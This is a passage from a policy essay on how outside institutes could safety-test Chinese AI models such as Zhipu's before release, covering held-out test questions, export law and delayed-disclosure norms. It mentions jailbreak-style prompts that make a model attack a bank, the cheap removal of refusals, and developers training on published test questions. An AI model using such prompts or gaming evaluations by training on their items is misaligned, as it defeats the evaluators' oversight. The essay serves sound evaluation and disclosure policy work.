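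The institute could instead test the model itself. Zhipu could, for example, put the weights of its next model on a server in Singapore two weeks before release. The institute could run its own questions without showing them to Zhipu, then tell the company which kinds of danger it had found. US export law would mostly not apply if the tests and findings contained no American technology. The international network of testing institutes has already used Singapore's Project Moonshot, a testing tool unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a pilot exercise. Bucknall and colleagues judge that general testing software of this kind probably exposes nothing sensitive.

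This would allow outside testing to happen earlier and would reveal little about what American evaluators look for. CAISI might even lend the institute some tests, provided that Zhipu never saw the questions and a lawyer had checked the arrangement. The institute would need staff who can test models well for hacking and biology capabilities, and both Zhipu and Western governments would have to trust its results. If China adopts its draft restrictions, Zhipu might need approval to send the weights of a very large model abroad. Somebody would also have to decide what happens if the results are bad, since Zhipu could still release the model the next day. An agreement to wait for the results before release would matter more than any technical detail of the testing.

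#### Publication by default

An evaluator could publish all its findings about a Chinese model unless it has a written reason not to. Zhipu, DeepSeek and everyone who uses their models could then read the findings. The evaluator would need less legal advice, and nobody could accuse it of helping one company in secret.

The rule works well for test methods and total scores, except that developers may train on published questions, so the evaluator has to keep writing new ones. Details of a dangerous capability need more care. Publishing a prompt that makes GLM-5.3 attack a bank saves a criminal some work, although a criminal with a few thousand dollars can already remove the refusals. A prompt that extracts a usable recipe for a weapon should stay private, even if that means Zhipu doesn't get it.

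For findings between these extremes, the evaluator could delay publication, as security researchers commonly do for software makers. It would send the details to Zhipu at once and commit to publishing them after, say, 60 days. It could argue that the exclusion for fundamental research covers the early copy. The argument would be much weaker if Zhipu could extend the delay, or if the evaluator often decided not to publish after all. BIS is not known to have ruled on this arrangement, which would be a good subject for a joint request for an advisory opinion.

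Developers should not apply the same default to weights. Publishing them lets foreigners test a model thoroughly, but the developer can't withdraw the model if the tests go badly. Lending testers the weights before publishing them allows nearly as thorough testing.
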